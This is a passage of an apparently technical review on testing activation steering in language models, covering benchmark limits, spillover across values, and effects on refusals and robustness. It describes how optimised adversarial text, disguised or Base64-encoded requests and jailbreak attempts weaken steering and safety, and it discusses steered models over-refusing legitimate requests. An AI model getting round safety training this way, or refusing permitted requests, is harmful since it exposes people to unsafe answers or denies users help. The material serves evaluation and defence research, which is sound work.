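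A 1-point limit was too strict for Raj's sample. Raj required the interval for each of three benchmarks to stay above the limit, with 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark in each round. Under the 1-point limit, no steering was the best permitted choice in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 met the limit again on new questions. Under a 3-point limit, 44 of 55 met it again. Raj notes that the failures at 1 point may partly reflect wide intervals rather than real damage.

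Testing each benchmark separately was sensible because an average could have hidden a loss on one behind a gain on another. MMLU was often the first to reach the limit on Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, was often first on the other three models.

The limit should depend on how serious mistakes are for the user. If a model's accuracy drops 3 points from 66%, it makes 37 errors per 100 questions instead of 34, which few people would notice. The same drop from 95% means 8 errors instead of 5. Choosing the limit after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because almost any loss can then be called acceptable.

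### Long reasoning, tool use and very large models

Most of these measurements come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and from short answers. The best recent evidence on long reasoning is Vitenko's study, which covers Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The study's steering vector makes a model continue its solution at points where it might otherwise stop to check.

Vitenko decided in advance to accept a drop in accuracy of at most 2 points. On the full GSM8K test, steering shortened the 1.7B model's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by only 0.82 points. On 500 harder problems from MATH, accuracy fell by 3.05 points, which is over the limit. On competition problems, it fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Testing on GSM8K alone would have missed these larger losses.

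Some of that loss comes from the intended effect going too far, since checks sometimes catch real mistakes. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much steering toward security or benevolence would disrupt a long calculation. At full strength, steering also made the 1.7B model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems, which the accuracy scores didn't show.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B toward honesty and compassion. Adding the same vector to every token lowered general performance more than steering only the tokens that a classifier marked as needing it. Steering every token also made the models repeat themselves heavily in conversations of 5 to 10 turns, a problem that benchmarks of single questions can't detect.

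There is very little evidence on how steering affects tool use. The studies that give accuracy figures here tested question answering and mathematics, not whether a steered model can still search a database or run code. Tool calls may be especially fragile, because one misplaced bracket can make a call fail. IFEval is the common benchmark closest to tool use, but following an instruction about length, as it requires, is much easier than completing a task through a dozen correct calls. An operator who steers an agent should test it on its own tasks.

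There is equally little evidence on steering models with more than 70 billion parameters toward a value. Vitenko's largest model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, and it was steered toward shorter reasoning rather than a value.

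## Measuring side effects on other values and on safety

Steering can change a model's advice on topics the operator didn't mean to affect, even if its grammar and benchmark scores stay the same. In the invented example from the first section, neither a fluency check nor MMLU would have revealed that the model now advised against taking in a neighbour whose house had flooded.

To find side effects, testers have to compare the steered and unsteered models on values other than the target. They also need to check safety behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, because steering toward an unrelated trait can weaken them.

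### The net steering effect

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that subtracts the effect on other values from the effect on the target value. A judge model reads a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and picks the one that emphasizes a given value more. A tie counts as half a win.

target effect = share of comparisons the steered answer wins on the target value

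spillover = the same share for each of the other values, averaged

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

Suppose answers steered toward security win 70% of comparisons on security and 70% on the other values. The net steering effect is zero, because the answers express values in general more strongly, not security in particular.

Pan and colleagues tested this on StackExchange questions about climate change. They grouped 12 candidate values, some taken from Schwartz's list, into four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. They built a steering vector for each of the four by subtracting the model's activations under a neutral prompt from those under a prompt that favours the value. They steered Llama 3.2 3B toward one value at a time on 200 questions. A DeepSeek model judged each comparison three times, with the answers in random order,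 and the majority verdict counted.

| Method | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Steering vector, corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

The correction, which the worked example below explains, more than doubled the net steering effect. Of the gain, 6.5 points came from lower win rates on the other values and only 1.6 from a stronger effect on the target. A win rate of 50% means no change from the unsteered model. The uncorrected vector had left the other values close to 50% on average, and the correction pushed that average below 50%.

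Pan and colleagues treat any spillover at or below 50% as good. That makes sense for a user who wants an answer focused on one value, but an operator who wants the other values left alone should count 42.9% as a side effect. One possible cause is the 256-token limit on answers, since covering one value in more detail leaves less room for the others. When a tenant asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, the uncorrected answer, steered toward accuracy, covered cost savings and property value. The corrected answer replaced these points with advice to measure the insulation and take photos as evidence.

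The net steering effect can be positive when steering fails. With the corrected vector for duties to future generations, the steered answers won only 48.8% of comparisons on that value, slightly fewer than if steering had done nothing. The net steering effect was still 2.7%, because the other values fell further. A tester should therefore report the target effect and the spillover as well as their difference. The spillover should be given for each value separately, because a rise in one value and a fall in another can cancel out in an average.

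A fluency test would have revealed little of this. On 50 of the questions, GPT-4o rated the writing 4.16 out of 5 without steering, 3.98 with the uncorrected vector and 4.00 with the corrected one.

### A plain instruction as the comparison

Instructing the model to emphasise the target value had a net steering effect of 16.9%, which was not significantly different from the corrected vector's 14.0% (p = 0.23). The wording of the instruction mattered more than the choice between the two methods. On 50 questions, three wordings had effects of 12.6%, 21.5% and 29.2%, compared with 15.3% for the corrected vector. The main comparison used the weakest wording, so a better prompt would probably have had a larger effect than the vector.

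However, the comparison is imperfect because Pan and colleagues used random sampling and a 200-token limit for the prompted answers, but neither for the steered and unsteered answers.

The two methods worked better together. On 100 questions, the instruction combined with the corrected vector at half strength reached 27.7%, compared with 17.1% for the instruction alone and 12.9% for the vector alone at full strength. Fluency and perplexity were almost the same as with the vector alone.

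These effects are still small. Even with the correction, the steered answers won 56.8% of comparisons on the target value, and on the larger Llama 3.1 8B the best vector had a net steering effect of 6.0%. The correction helped in most other settings Pan and colleagues tried, including Qwen2.5 7B, sets of 8 to 12 climate values, and a set of four values from medical ethics.

### Judges that disagree on answers but agree on averages

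Judging which of two answers emphasizes social justice more is often hard. When GPT-4o judged 7,200 of the comparisons again, it agreed with the DeepSeek model on 59.2% of them (kappa 0.393). Yet the two judges' verdicts gave nearly identical net steering effects for the corrected vector on the same questions, 15.4% and 15.3%. Each figure averages hundreds of comparisons, so random disagreements mostly cancel out.

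The two judges' averages were within 2 points of each other for seven of the nine methods tested, but about 5 and 7 points apart for the other two. Those gaps are as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging also can't remove a bias that both judges share.

Four people also labelled 240 comparisons. Pan and colleagues excluded a fifth, whose labels barely correlated with the others'. The four people's majority verdicts agreed with the DeepSeek model's at a kappa of 0.51. On the target value, they chose the steered answer outright in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. On other values, the figures were 14% and 12%. People therefore noticed the stronger effect on the target, but these figures can't confirm that the other values fell, because they omit how often people preferred the unsteered answer.

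### Why a push toward one value moves another

The four climate vectors overlapped, as ConVA's vectors did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Pan and colleagues attribute much of this overlap to a general tendency to express opinions, which every vector captures because each one comes from comparing value-laden text with neutral text.

Take two vectors of length one, for security and conformity, with an invented cosine similarity of 0.7. If an operator adds only the security vector, the activations move 1 unit along the security direction and also 0.7 units along the conformity direction. The operator can cancel the second movement by subtracting some of the conformity vector. If a is the weight on security and b the weight on conformity, they have to satisfy:

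a + 0.7·b = 1 (movement along security)

0.7·a + b = 0 (movement along conformity)

The solution is a = 1 / (1 − 0.7²) = 1.96 and b = −0.7 · 1.96 = −1.37. The weight on security is almost 2 because subtracting the conformity vector also cancels part of the movement toward security.

For any number of values, the same calculation is:

α = G⁻¹·w

Here w lists how much emphasis the operator wants on each value, α lists the weights to use, and G is the Gram matrix, a table of the cosine similarities between every pair of vectors. The correction requires no training, and G is small (4 × 4 in the climate experiment).

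The corrected push is longer than the original one. Its length is:

√(a² + b² + 2·0.7·a·b) = 1.40

| Push | Movement along security | Movement along conformity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vector alone | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Corrected | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Corrected and shortened to the original length | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

A push that is 40% longer is more likely to damage the text, so a fair comparison uses pushes of the same length. At equal length, the corrected push moves 29% less toward security than the uncorrected one. The more two vectors overlap, the longer the corrected push must be to keep the same movement toward the target value. The vectors for social justice and duties to future generations have a cosine of 0.87, and correcting for that overlap alone makes the push about twice as long.

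A longer vector could also explain part of the correction's success, because Pan and colleagues used the same strength setting for both versions and don't report their lengths separately. Length probably doesn't explain all of the success, because in a 20-question test the uncorrected vector reached only 11.7% at a strength of 45, while the corrected one reached 13.3% at a strength of 20. But with so few questions, differences of 10 points can be due to chance.

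The correction protects only the values the operator includes in the matrix. If the matrix has no vector for honesty, steering toward security can still move the model along the honesty direction. The cancellation is exact only at the layer where the operator adds the vectors, and later layers can mix the values again.

### When related values should move together

Cancelling every overlap between values is a mistake if the operator wants related values to rise together. When Pan and colleagues asked for equal emphasis on social justice and duties to future generations, the uncorrected vectors had a net steering effect of 15.5%, compared with 3.5% for the corrected ones.

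Schwartz's circle predicts some spillover even when the operator asks for a single value, and Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering vectors have the same structure. They used a finer version of the circle with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart, so the expected similarity of two values that are k steps apart is:

expected similarity = cos(k · 18°)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues compared these figures with the cosine similarities between the actual vectors in Qwen3.5 9B.

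| Method | Rank correlation, base model | Rank correlation, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Three methods that train the vector directly on preferred answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Even the best result is far from a perfect match, and the match is weaker in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use. The methods in the last row steered the target value about as well as the others, but their results had no significant correlation with the circle, with or without instruction tuning.

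Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value and measured how often the model chose answers favouring each of the other 19. With CAA and similar methods, values compatible with the target tended to rise and opposing ones to fall. With methods that train the vector directly, the changes in other values were less predictable. Two vectors with the same control success rate can therefore have very different side effects.

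Before making these comparisons, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, and they similarly removed the average effects from the steering results. This isolates what is specific to each pair of values, but it also removes any effect that raises all values, such as the opinionated tone that Pan and colleagues describe. The adjusted results could therefore match the circle even if steering raised opposing values along with the target.

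A change that fits the value circle can still be unwanted. A bank that steers its assistant toward security may not want it to discourage customers from trying a new career, even though security and stimulation are also opposed in people. As with benchmarks, the operator should decide in advance how much change in each value is acceptable.

### Two linked cultural axes

Researchers can also compare the effects of steering with human survey data. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered models along two axes that sociologists use to compare countries: traditional to secular-rational values, and survival to self-expression values. Survival values put physical and economic security first.

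Dang and colleagues wrote 600 dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. They used half to build the steering vectors and choose the settings, and tested on the other half. They scored answers by the probabilities the model gave to options A and B. This measures what the model would choose, whereas the judges in the climate experiment measured only what it emphasised. An answer can mention the flooded neighbour's needs less often and still recommend taking him in, so a tester should measure both.

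They define an entanglement ratio:

E = size of the movement along the other axis / size of the movement along the intended axis

A ratio of 0 means only the intended axis moved, and 1 means the other axis moved just as far. The table also shows accuracy on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. The combined method adds a description of a country's typical values to the prompt.

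| Model | E, vector alone | E, vector and prompt | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, vector alone | Accuracy, vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 58.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 60.8% | 56.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 73.4% | 70.7% | 70.0% |

With the vector alone, the models moved almost as far along the other axis as along the intended one, but their benchmark accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. The benchmark alone would not have revealed this large shift in values. For Gemma, adding the prompt reduced the entanglement slightly but lowered accuracy by another 2.8 points. Building the vector with the prompt already in place lowered Gemma's accuracy to 53.0%.

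The averages also combine areas of life with different ratios. For Llama with the vector and prompt, the ratio was 0.36 in legal dilemmas and 0.83 in workplace ones, so an operator who tested only legal questions would underestimate the spillover in an assistant for office workers.

People's survey scores on the two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the entanglement in the models mirrors a real social pattern. The evidence for this is limited. The correlation measures how closely countries' scores on one axis track their scores on the other, while the entanglement ratio compares the sizes of two changes within one model, so 0.474 and 0.72 aren't on the same scale. The ratio also doesn't measure direction. If steering toward secular-rational values moved a model toward survival, against the human pattern, the ratio would be the same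 as for an equal move toward self-expression. And a link between countries' averages doesn't imply that a person who becomes less religious will also value self-expression more.

### Honesty, bias and social behaviour

Steering can also affect behaviours that developers train into models for safety. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 18 datasets that covers nine areas, including refusals, bias, hallucination (made-up or unsupported claims), reasoning and moral judgement. They tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The methods aimed to reduce hallucinations, reduce bias and, as a test of robustness, weaken refusals. For each target, they measured the effect on all the other areas.

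They summarise the side effects in one number:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all non-target datasets)

Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out. If steering changes four other scores by +20, −20, 0 and 0 points, the plain average is zero, but this formula gives 14.1. The formula also gives large changes more weight than small ones. Its result can't be subtracted from the study's score for success on the target, because that score measures the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 90% to 95% on the target counts as 50%, while a fall from 95% to 90% elsewhere counts as 5 points.

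The latest version, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports these largest shifts:

- Social behaviours got worse by up to 76%. They include flattering users, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.
- Accuracy on simple moral dilemmas fell by up to 26% when the target was weaker refusals.
- Agreement with political statements moved by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another when the target was fewer hallucinations.

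These are extremes from many combinations of model, method and target, so a typical shift is smaller. The political result is still a reason not to assume that a harmless target has harmless side effects. Few people would object to steering a model to make up fewer facts, or think to check its politics afterwards. The direction of the political shift differed between models, so a test on one model can't show which way another will move.

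In their standard setup, Siu and colleagues rejected steering settings that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much, but all five methods still had substantial side effects. A steered model can therefore behave normally on everyday requests even though its social behaviour or moral judgement has changed.

None of the targets was one of Schwartz's values, so an operator can't tell from these figures how much a security or benevolence vector would change the same behaviours.

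### Refusals of harmful requests

Steering toward a personality trait can change how often a model complies with harmful requests, even if the trait is unrelated to refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, from the Technical University of Munich, used CAA to steer six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits and attitudes such as openness, sycophancy and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The researchers gave the models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was unsafe.

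On plain requests, steering typically changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15%. When the prompts included simple attempts to get around the model's safety training, the share rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%, depending on the trait. Steering toward openness or sycophancy generally made the models less safe. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them refuse more often, which would be hard to predict from the trait's name.

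The researchers attribute these differences to how much each steering vector overlaps with the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. In five of the six models, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the share of unsafe answers, but in the smallest model it accounted for only 2%. Judging by the reported p-values, each figure rests on only about nine vectors, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from the vectors, their effect on safety shrank, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

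This is the same problem as the overlap between security and conformity, with refusal in place of conformity. The overlap may involve more than one direction, though. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that steering made Qwen2.5 7B less safe for every behaviour and every type of adversarial prompt tested, and argues that no single known direction captures all of the harmful part of a steering vector.

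Of the traits tested, openness is the closest to Schwartz's self-direction and stimulation, so checking refusals is especially important when steering toward independence or novelty. A vector for conformity might have the opposite effect, but the value's name alone is not a reliable way to predict this.

A model that refuses everything gives no unsafe answers but is useless, so the Munich researchers also counted how often the models refused 100 harmless requests. If steering toward security cuts unsafe answers from 10% to 5% but makes the model refuse a fifth of ordinary questions about medicines, the steered model is worse for most users.

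### Testing many values at once

An operator who steers toward one of Schwartz's ten values has nine others to check, plus refusals and perhaps honesty and bias. The more tests there are, the more likely one is to show a change by chance. If steering has no effect on any of the nine other values and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

This figure assumes that the tests are independent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by nine and treat a change as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0056. This makes small changes harder to detect, so the test needs more questions.

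The operator can use a non-inferiority test for a safety behaviour, as for benchmarks, but it needs a large sample. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and the steered model refuses them all. The true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 3%, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no unsafe answers about 5% of the time. An assistant that receives thousands of harmful requests a day could then give dozens of unsafe answers daily.

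## Testing with prompts that push against the value

Some users of a model steered toward the value of security will ask it to play a gambler or argue with its advice, and a few may paste in text designed to remove the value. Steering that works well on neutral questions can fail on these prompts, and it can also do damage that neutral questions don't reveal.

### Four cells

In the basic test, the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, first with a neutral prompt and then with one that opposes the target value, which gives four conditions. In the invented results below, "control" means the control success rate, and a judge model rates fluency and relevance from 0 to 2.

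| Model and prompt | Control | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, neutral | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| Unsteered, opposing | 0.10 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| Steered, neutral | 0.80 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Steered, opposing | 0.72 | 1.50 | 1.30 |

The opposing prompt lowers the steered model's control by 0.08. But steering's own contribution, the gap between the steered and unsteered models, goes up:

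neutral prompt: 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35

opposing prompt: 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62

Reporting only the drop of 0.08 would suggest that the prompt slightly weakened the steering, while reporting only the contribution of 0.62 would suggest that the prompt strengthened it. The operator needs both figures, because the drop shows how much less often users under these conditions will get an answer that favours the value, and the contribution shows how much lower that rate would be without steering.

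Steering contributes more with the opposing prompt partly because there is more room to improve. With the neutral prompt, 55% of the unsteered answers fail to favour the value, and steering raises control by 64% of the possible gain (0.35 / 0.55). With the opposing prompt, 90% fail, and steering achieves 69% of the possible gain (0.62 / 0.90). As a share of the possible gain, steering is therefore about equally effective with both prompts.

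The other columns show that steering lowers fluency by 0.05 with the neutral prompt and by 0.45 with the opposing one, and that relevance falls even more. ConVA's role-play test would not have detected these larger drops under the opposing prompt.

The neutral prompt should have the same form as the opposing one. If the opposing prompt tells the model to play someone who loves risk, the neutral one could tell it to play someone who loves jazz. Otherwise researchers may mistake an effect of role-play in general for an effect of opposition.

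### Grades of pressure

One opposing prompt says little about others, so a tester should apply several grades of pressure and report each separately.

| Grade | Example for a model steered toward security |
|---|---|
| Role-play instruction | "Answer as someone who enjoys taking risks" |
| Argument over several turns | A user disputes each answer and offers new reasons |
| Optimised text | Wording that software has tuned to remove the value |

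The tester should also vary the topic, language and format of the questions without opposing the value. If control falls as much when the question is in Chinese as when the prompt opposes the value, the steering may be fragile in general rather than especially weak against opposition.

Argument over several turns is the hardest form of pressure to standardise, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simulator in which one language model tries to persuade another. The listener is instructed to become more resistant when the persuader gives orders or repeats an argument. The simulator tests persuaders, but a tester could replace the listener with a steered model and record the turn at which its answers stop reflecting the value. The paper argues that a general role-play prompt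 can't reliably produce behaviour that changes over a conversation. A simulated user would therefore need explicit rules, such as when to add a reason and when to get impatient.

This test needs a neutral conversation of the same length for comparison. Without it, a tester could mistake the gradual fading that Kim and colleagues observed for successful persuasion.

### A control channel outside the prompt

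The best evidence on optimised text comes from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. They argue that language models are easy to talk out of a behaviour because instructions and ordinary text share one input. An ordinary model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text it is writing. If f stands for the kind of text, the probability of the next token is:

P(token | text so far) = Σ P(token | text so far, f) · P(f | text so far)

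The sum runs over every possible f. The last factor is the weak point, because whoever writes the prompt can change it.

An invented example shows how the formula applies to a whole recommendation. Suppose cautious text recommends a permanent job 90% of the time and adventurous text does so 20% of the time. If the prompt leads the model to assign a 90% probability to the text being cautious, it recommends the job with a probability of 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.83. If an opposing prompt lowers the 90% to 20%, the probability of recommending the job falls to 0.34. Setting f to "cautious" directly would give 0.90 with either prompt. In practice the prompt can still have some influence, because the choice of each token also depends on it directly.

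Castillo and colleagues built such a setting into a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They divided the training documents into segments and used a sparse autoencoder to label each segment with whichever of 844 features it contained. The model received these labels through a separate encoder. It can read the labels as it writes, but the text can't change them. They also spliced the training text so that earlier words would predict later ones less well, which encouraged the model to rely on the labels. When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them itself.

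The researchers compared Mancelle with three open models of similar size, which they steered with a prompt, LoRA, an averaged vector like CAA's and a vector from a linear classifier. They also fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B to follow steering prompts. The targets were 50 concepts, such as electrical circuits, rather than values. GPT-5.6 Luna rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2, before and after the researchers added optimised text to the question.

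| Model and method | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LoRA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, averaged vector | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% |
| SmolLM3 3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow steering prompts | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |

Prompt steering on Qwen lost almost all its effect. Its final concept score of 0.32 was close to the 0.29 that the unsteered model scored on a larger set of 100 concepts. Fluency rose from 1.56 to 1.71, so a test that measured only fluency would have shown an improvement. It probably rose because the steering prompt had made the answers slightly awkward and the optimised text cancelled the prompt.

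The share kept can also mislead, because a method that barely steers starts with a low score. In a second test with another kind of optimised text, prompt steering on a Pythia model without the extra fine-tuning went from 0.44 to 0.51, so it kept more than 100%. For this test, Castillo and colleagues also counted broken concepts. They looked only at concepts that a method had clearly expressed in reasonably fluent answers, and called one broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than 0.5. Prompt steering on Qwen had 37 of 39 concepts broken, and Mancelle had 2 of 37. In the same test, Mancelle's rating for following the user's instruction fell from 1.80 to 1.67, though its fluency hardly changed.

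Mancelle is robust, but its fluency was about 0.95 with or without the optimised text, far below Qwen's. However, the judge tended to rate texts lower than people did. It gave a 1 to 73 of the 88 texts that people had rated 2, and matched human fluency ratings exactly only 42% of the time. Mancelle also scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. Qwen had far more training, so the gap between it and Mancelle doesn't measure how much the channel reduces performance.

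In a smaller but fairer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of about the same size on the same data. Under the various optimised texts, the version with the channel ended with concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, while the ordinary model's best was 0.83. This suggests that the design provides much of the protection. However, an attacker who could write directly into Mancelle's internal layers removed most of the steering.

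### Side effects that appear only under pressure

An opposing or unusual prompt can also expose side effects on behaviours other than the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the absence of such side effects specificity and divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
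- Robust specificity: it keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change.

They tested five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One target was to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. For this target, they also tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, and whether they did so when the same requests were disguised.

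The table shows safety scores for Llama 3.1 8B, steered with an averaged vector. A score of 1 means no answer was harmful.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Steered | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Steering lowered the score by 4 points on plain requests and by 28 on disguised ones. A tester who used only plain requests would have called the vector safe, and one who never tested the unsteered model would have blamed steering for the model's existing weakness against disguised requests. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, the change in score on plain requests ranged from −10 to +5 points, while scores on disguised requests always fell, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé describe the drops for Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%, but these percentages are relative to its unsteered score of 0.55.

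The second target showed the same pattern without an attack. This target, also used by Zhang and colleagues, was trusting a passage in the prompt over what the model learned in training. The related behaviour was answering from memory. Without a passage, steering changed accuracy by at most 7 points. The researchers then added a passage on a similar topic that didn't answer the question, such as one about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994. Accuracy fell in all 20 combinations, by 10 to 25 points. With the averaged vector, Qwen2.5 7B went from 25% to 4%.

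Goyal and Daumé tried to prevent these losses by adding examples of the related behaviour to the training data, but this made little difference for the refusal target. One of the five methods also removes the overlap between the target direction and the direction for genuine refusals, much like the correction Pan and colleagues used for values. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B still lost 25 points on disguised requests. Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations and found that those for disguised requests lie close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests may affect both. The plot compresses thousands of dimensions into two, so it only suggests this explanation.

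None of these targets was one of Schwartz's values. Still, if an operator steers toward security and finds benevolence unchanged on plain questions, they should measure benevolence again with opposing prompts and irrelevant passages.

### One setting, changed conditions

In real use, an operator usually sets the steering strength once and can't adjust it for each prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test steering under this restriction in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They choose a strength using plain multiple-choice questions, then keep it fixed while they change the conditions.

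The table shows CAA steering toward refusal. Each figure is the average probability that the model gave to the refusal, out of two possible answers. The role prompt told the model that it was taking part in an evaluation of steering. The added rule was never to coordinate with other AI systems and always to side with humans. The encoded questions were in Base64, which turns text into letters, digits and symbols.

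| Model | Plain | Role prompt | Options 1 and 2 instead of A and B | Added rule | Encoded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Control remained fairly good with the role prompt and the new option labels. The added rule reduced control more in three of the four models. When the questions were encoded, all four scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the steering is brittle, but the models may have failed to decode the questions.

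The unsteered model's scores under the same conditions would help separate these explanations, but the tables for changed conditions contain only steered scores. When the role prompt raises Llama 2 13B's score from 0.75 to 0.86, we can't tell whether the steering became stronger or the prompt alone made the model refuse more.

The benchmark also requires a method to work on plain questions, keep at least 80% of its score on those questions in the worst condition, and lose no more than 2 points on ability benchmarks. For refusal, Ding and colleagues tested CAA and ITI on four models. All eight combinations failed the plain-question requirement, so most of the problem was present before the prompts were changed.

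Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the third mark, and that result shows a flaw in the measure. A method that scores 0.625 or less on plain questions passes even if the new conditions reduce the model to guessing, because the score for guessing, 0.5, is 80% of 0.625. Gemma passed because its score fell only from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original. Llama 2 7B failed because it kept only 66% of its score, although it scored higher than Gemma in every column.

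Ding and colleagues also report that translating the benchmark's questions into Chinese could weaken control. Building the CAA vectors from a tenth of the examples made little difference for refusal, despite the paper's general warning about scarce data. The refusal results are safer to rely on than the hallucination results, because the plain hallucination scores on Llama 2 7B are identical to those for another behaviour, which suggests a copying error.

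### When resistance is a fault

A high score under pressure, which has so far counted as success, may also mean that the model ignores users who have a good reason to set the value aside. Suppose the would-be baker from the earlier example writes, "I have two years of savings and I've made up my mind. Help me plan the bakery." A model that keeps urging her to stay in her job would pass a test of resistance without giving her the help she asked for.

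Both studies that test control under pressure use some adversarial prompts that a model might reasonably be expected to follow. Much of the optimised text in *Steerable by Design* reads like an ordinary request to avoid a topic, so Mancelle's 92% partly measures how often it ignores users' requests. *FaithSteer-BENCH* counts the rule about siding with humans as an attack, but many operators would want a model to follow it.

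The case for firm values is strongest when giving in would harm someone else. If a user wants help persuading an elderly father to put his savings into a friend's venture, a model steered toward security should keep pointing out the risk to the father. Firmness also matters when the opposing text comes from a source other than the user. For example, a web page the model reads while researching pensions shouldn't be able to change its advice. If a value disappears after a few polite requests, the operator can't promise how the model will behave.

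One argument for user control is that people rank values differently. How much safety to give up for a new career is mostly the baker's own decision, and she knows her circumstances better than the operator does. Users can also correct an operator's mistakes. If a steering vector for security discourages people from travelling or changing jobs, users can limit the damage by telling the model to leave security aside. If the model doesn't accept such corrections, it repeats the mistake in every conversation.

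These arguments apply to different prompts, so we can't use a single resistance score to decide between them. The test needs one set of opposing prompts that ought to fail and another that ought to succeed. The second set could include requests to argue the other side in a debate, write a reckless character, or help with a risk the user has already accepted. In the invented results below, the hold rate is the share of prompts in the first set where the model keeps the value, and the yield rate is the share in the second set where it does what the user asks.

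| Model | Hold rate | Yield rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% | 95% |
| Steered, version A | 98% | 20% |
| Steered, version B | 85% | 88% |

Version A scores 13 points higher than Version B on resistance, but Version B follows legitimate requests more than four times as often. Compared with the unsteered model, the rate of following legitimate requests is 75 points lower for Version A and 7 points lower for Version B. A tester who measured only resistance would rate Version A higher.

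The two sets should use similar wording, or a model could score well by reacting to phrases such as "ignore" or "play the part of". The operator must also assign prompts to the sets before seeing any results. Several people, including some who represent users, should sort the prompts independently, because an operator working alone may put every inconvenient request in the set that ought to fail.

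## Choosing a steering strength and comparing methods

A steering vector can look harmless at one strength and ruin the text at twice that strength. An operator therefore has to choose the strength as carefully as the method, and anyone comparing two methods has to check that the one with better results wasn't just applied more weakly.

### Sweeping the strength

1. Before running anything, decide the largest acceptable loss for each kind of damage.
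2. Split the questions into a development set and a test set.
3. Run the model on the development set at a range of strengths, including zero.
4. Plot control against each kind of damage. Each plot is a trade-off curve.
5. Among the strengths that stay within every limit, choose the one with the most control.
6. Run the unsteered model and the chosen setting once on the test set, and report those results.

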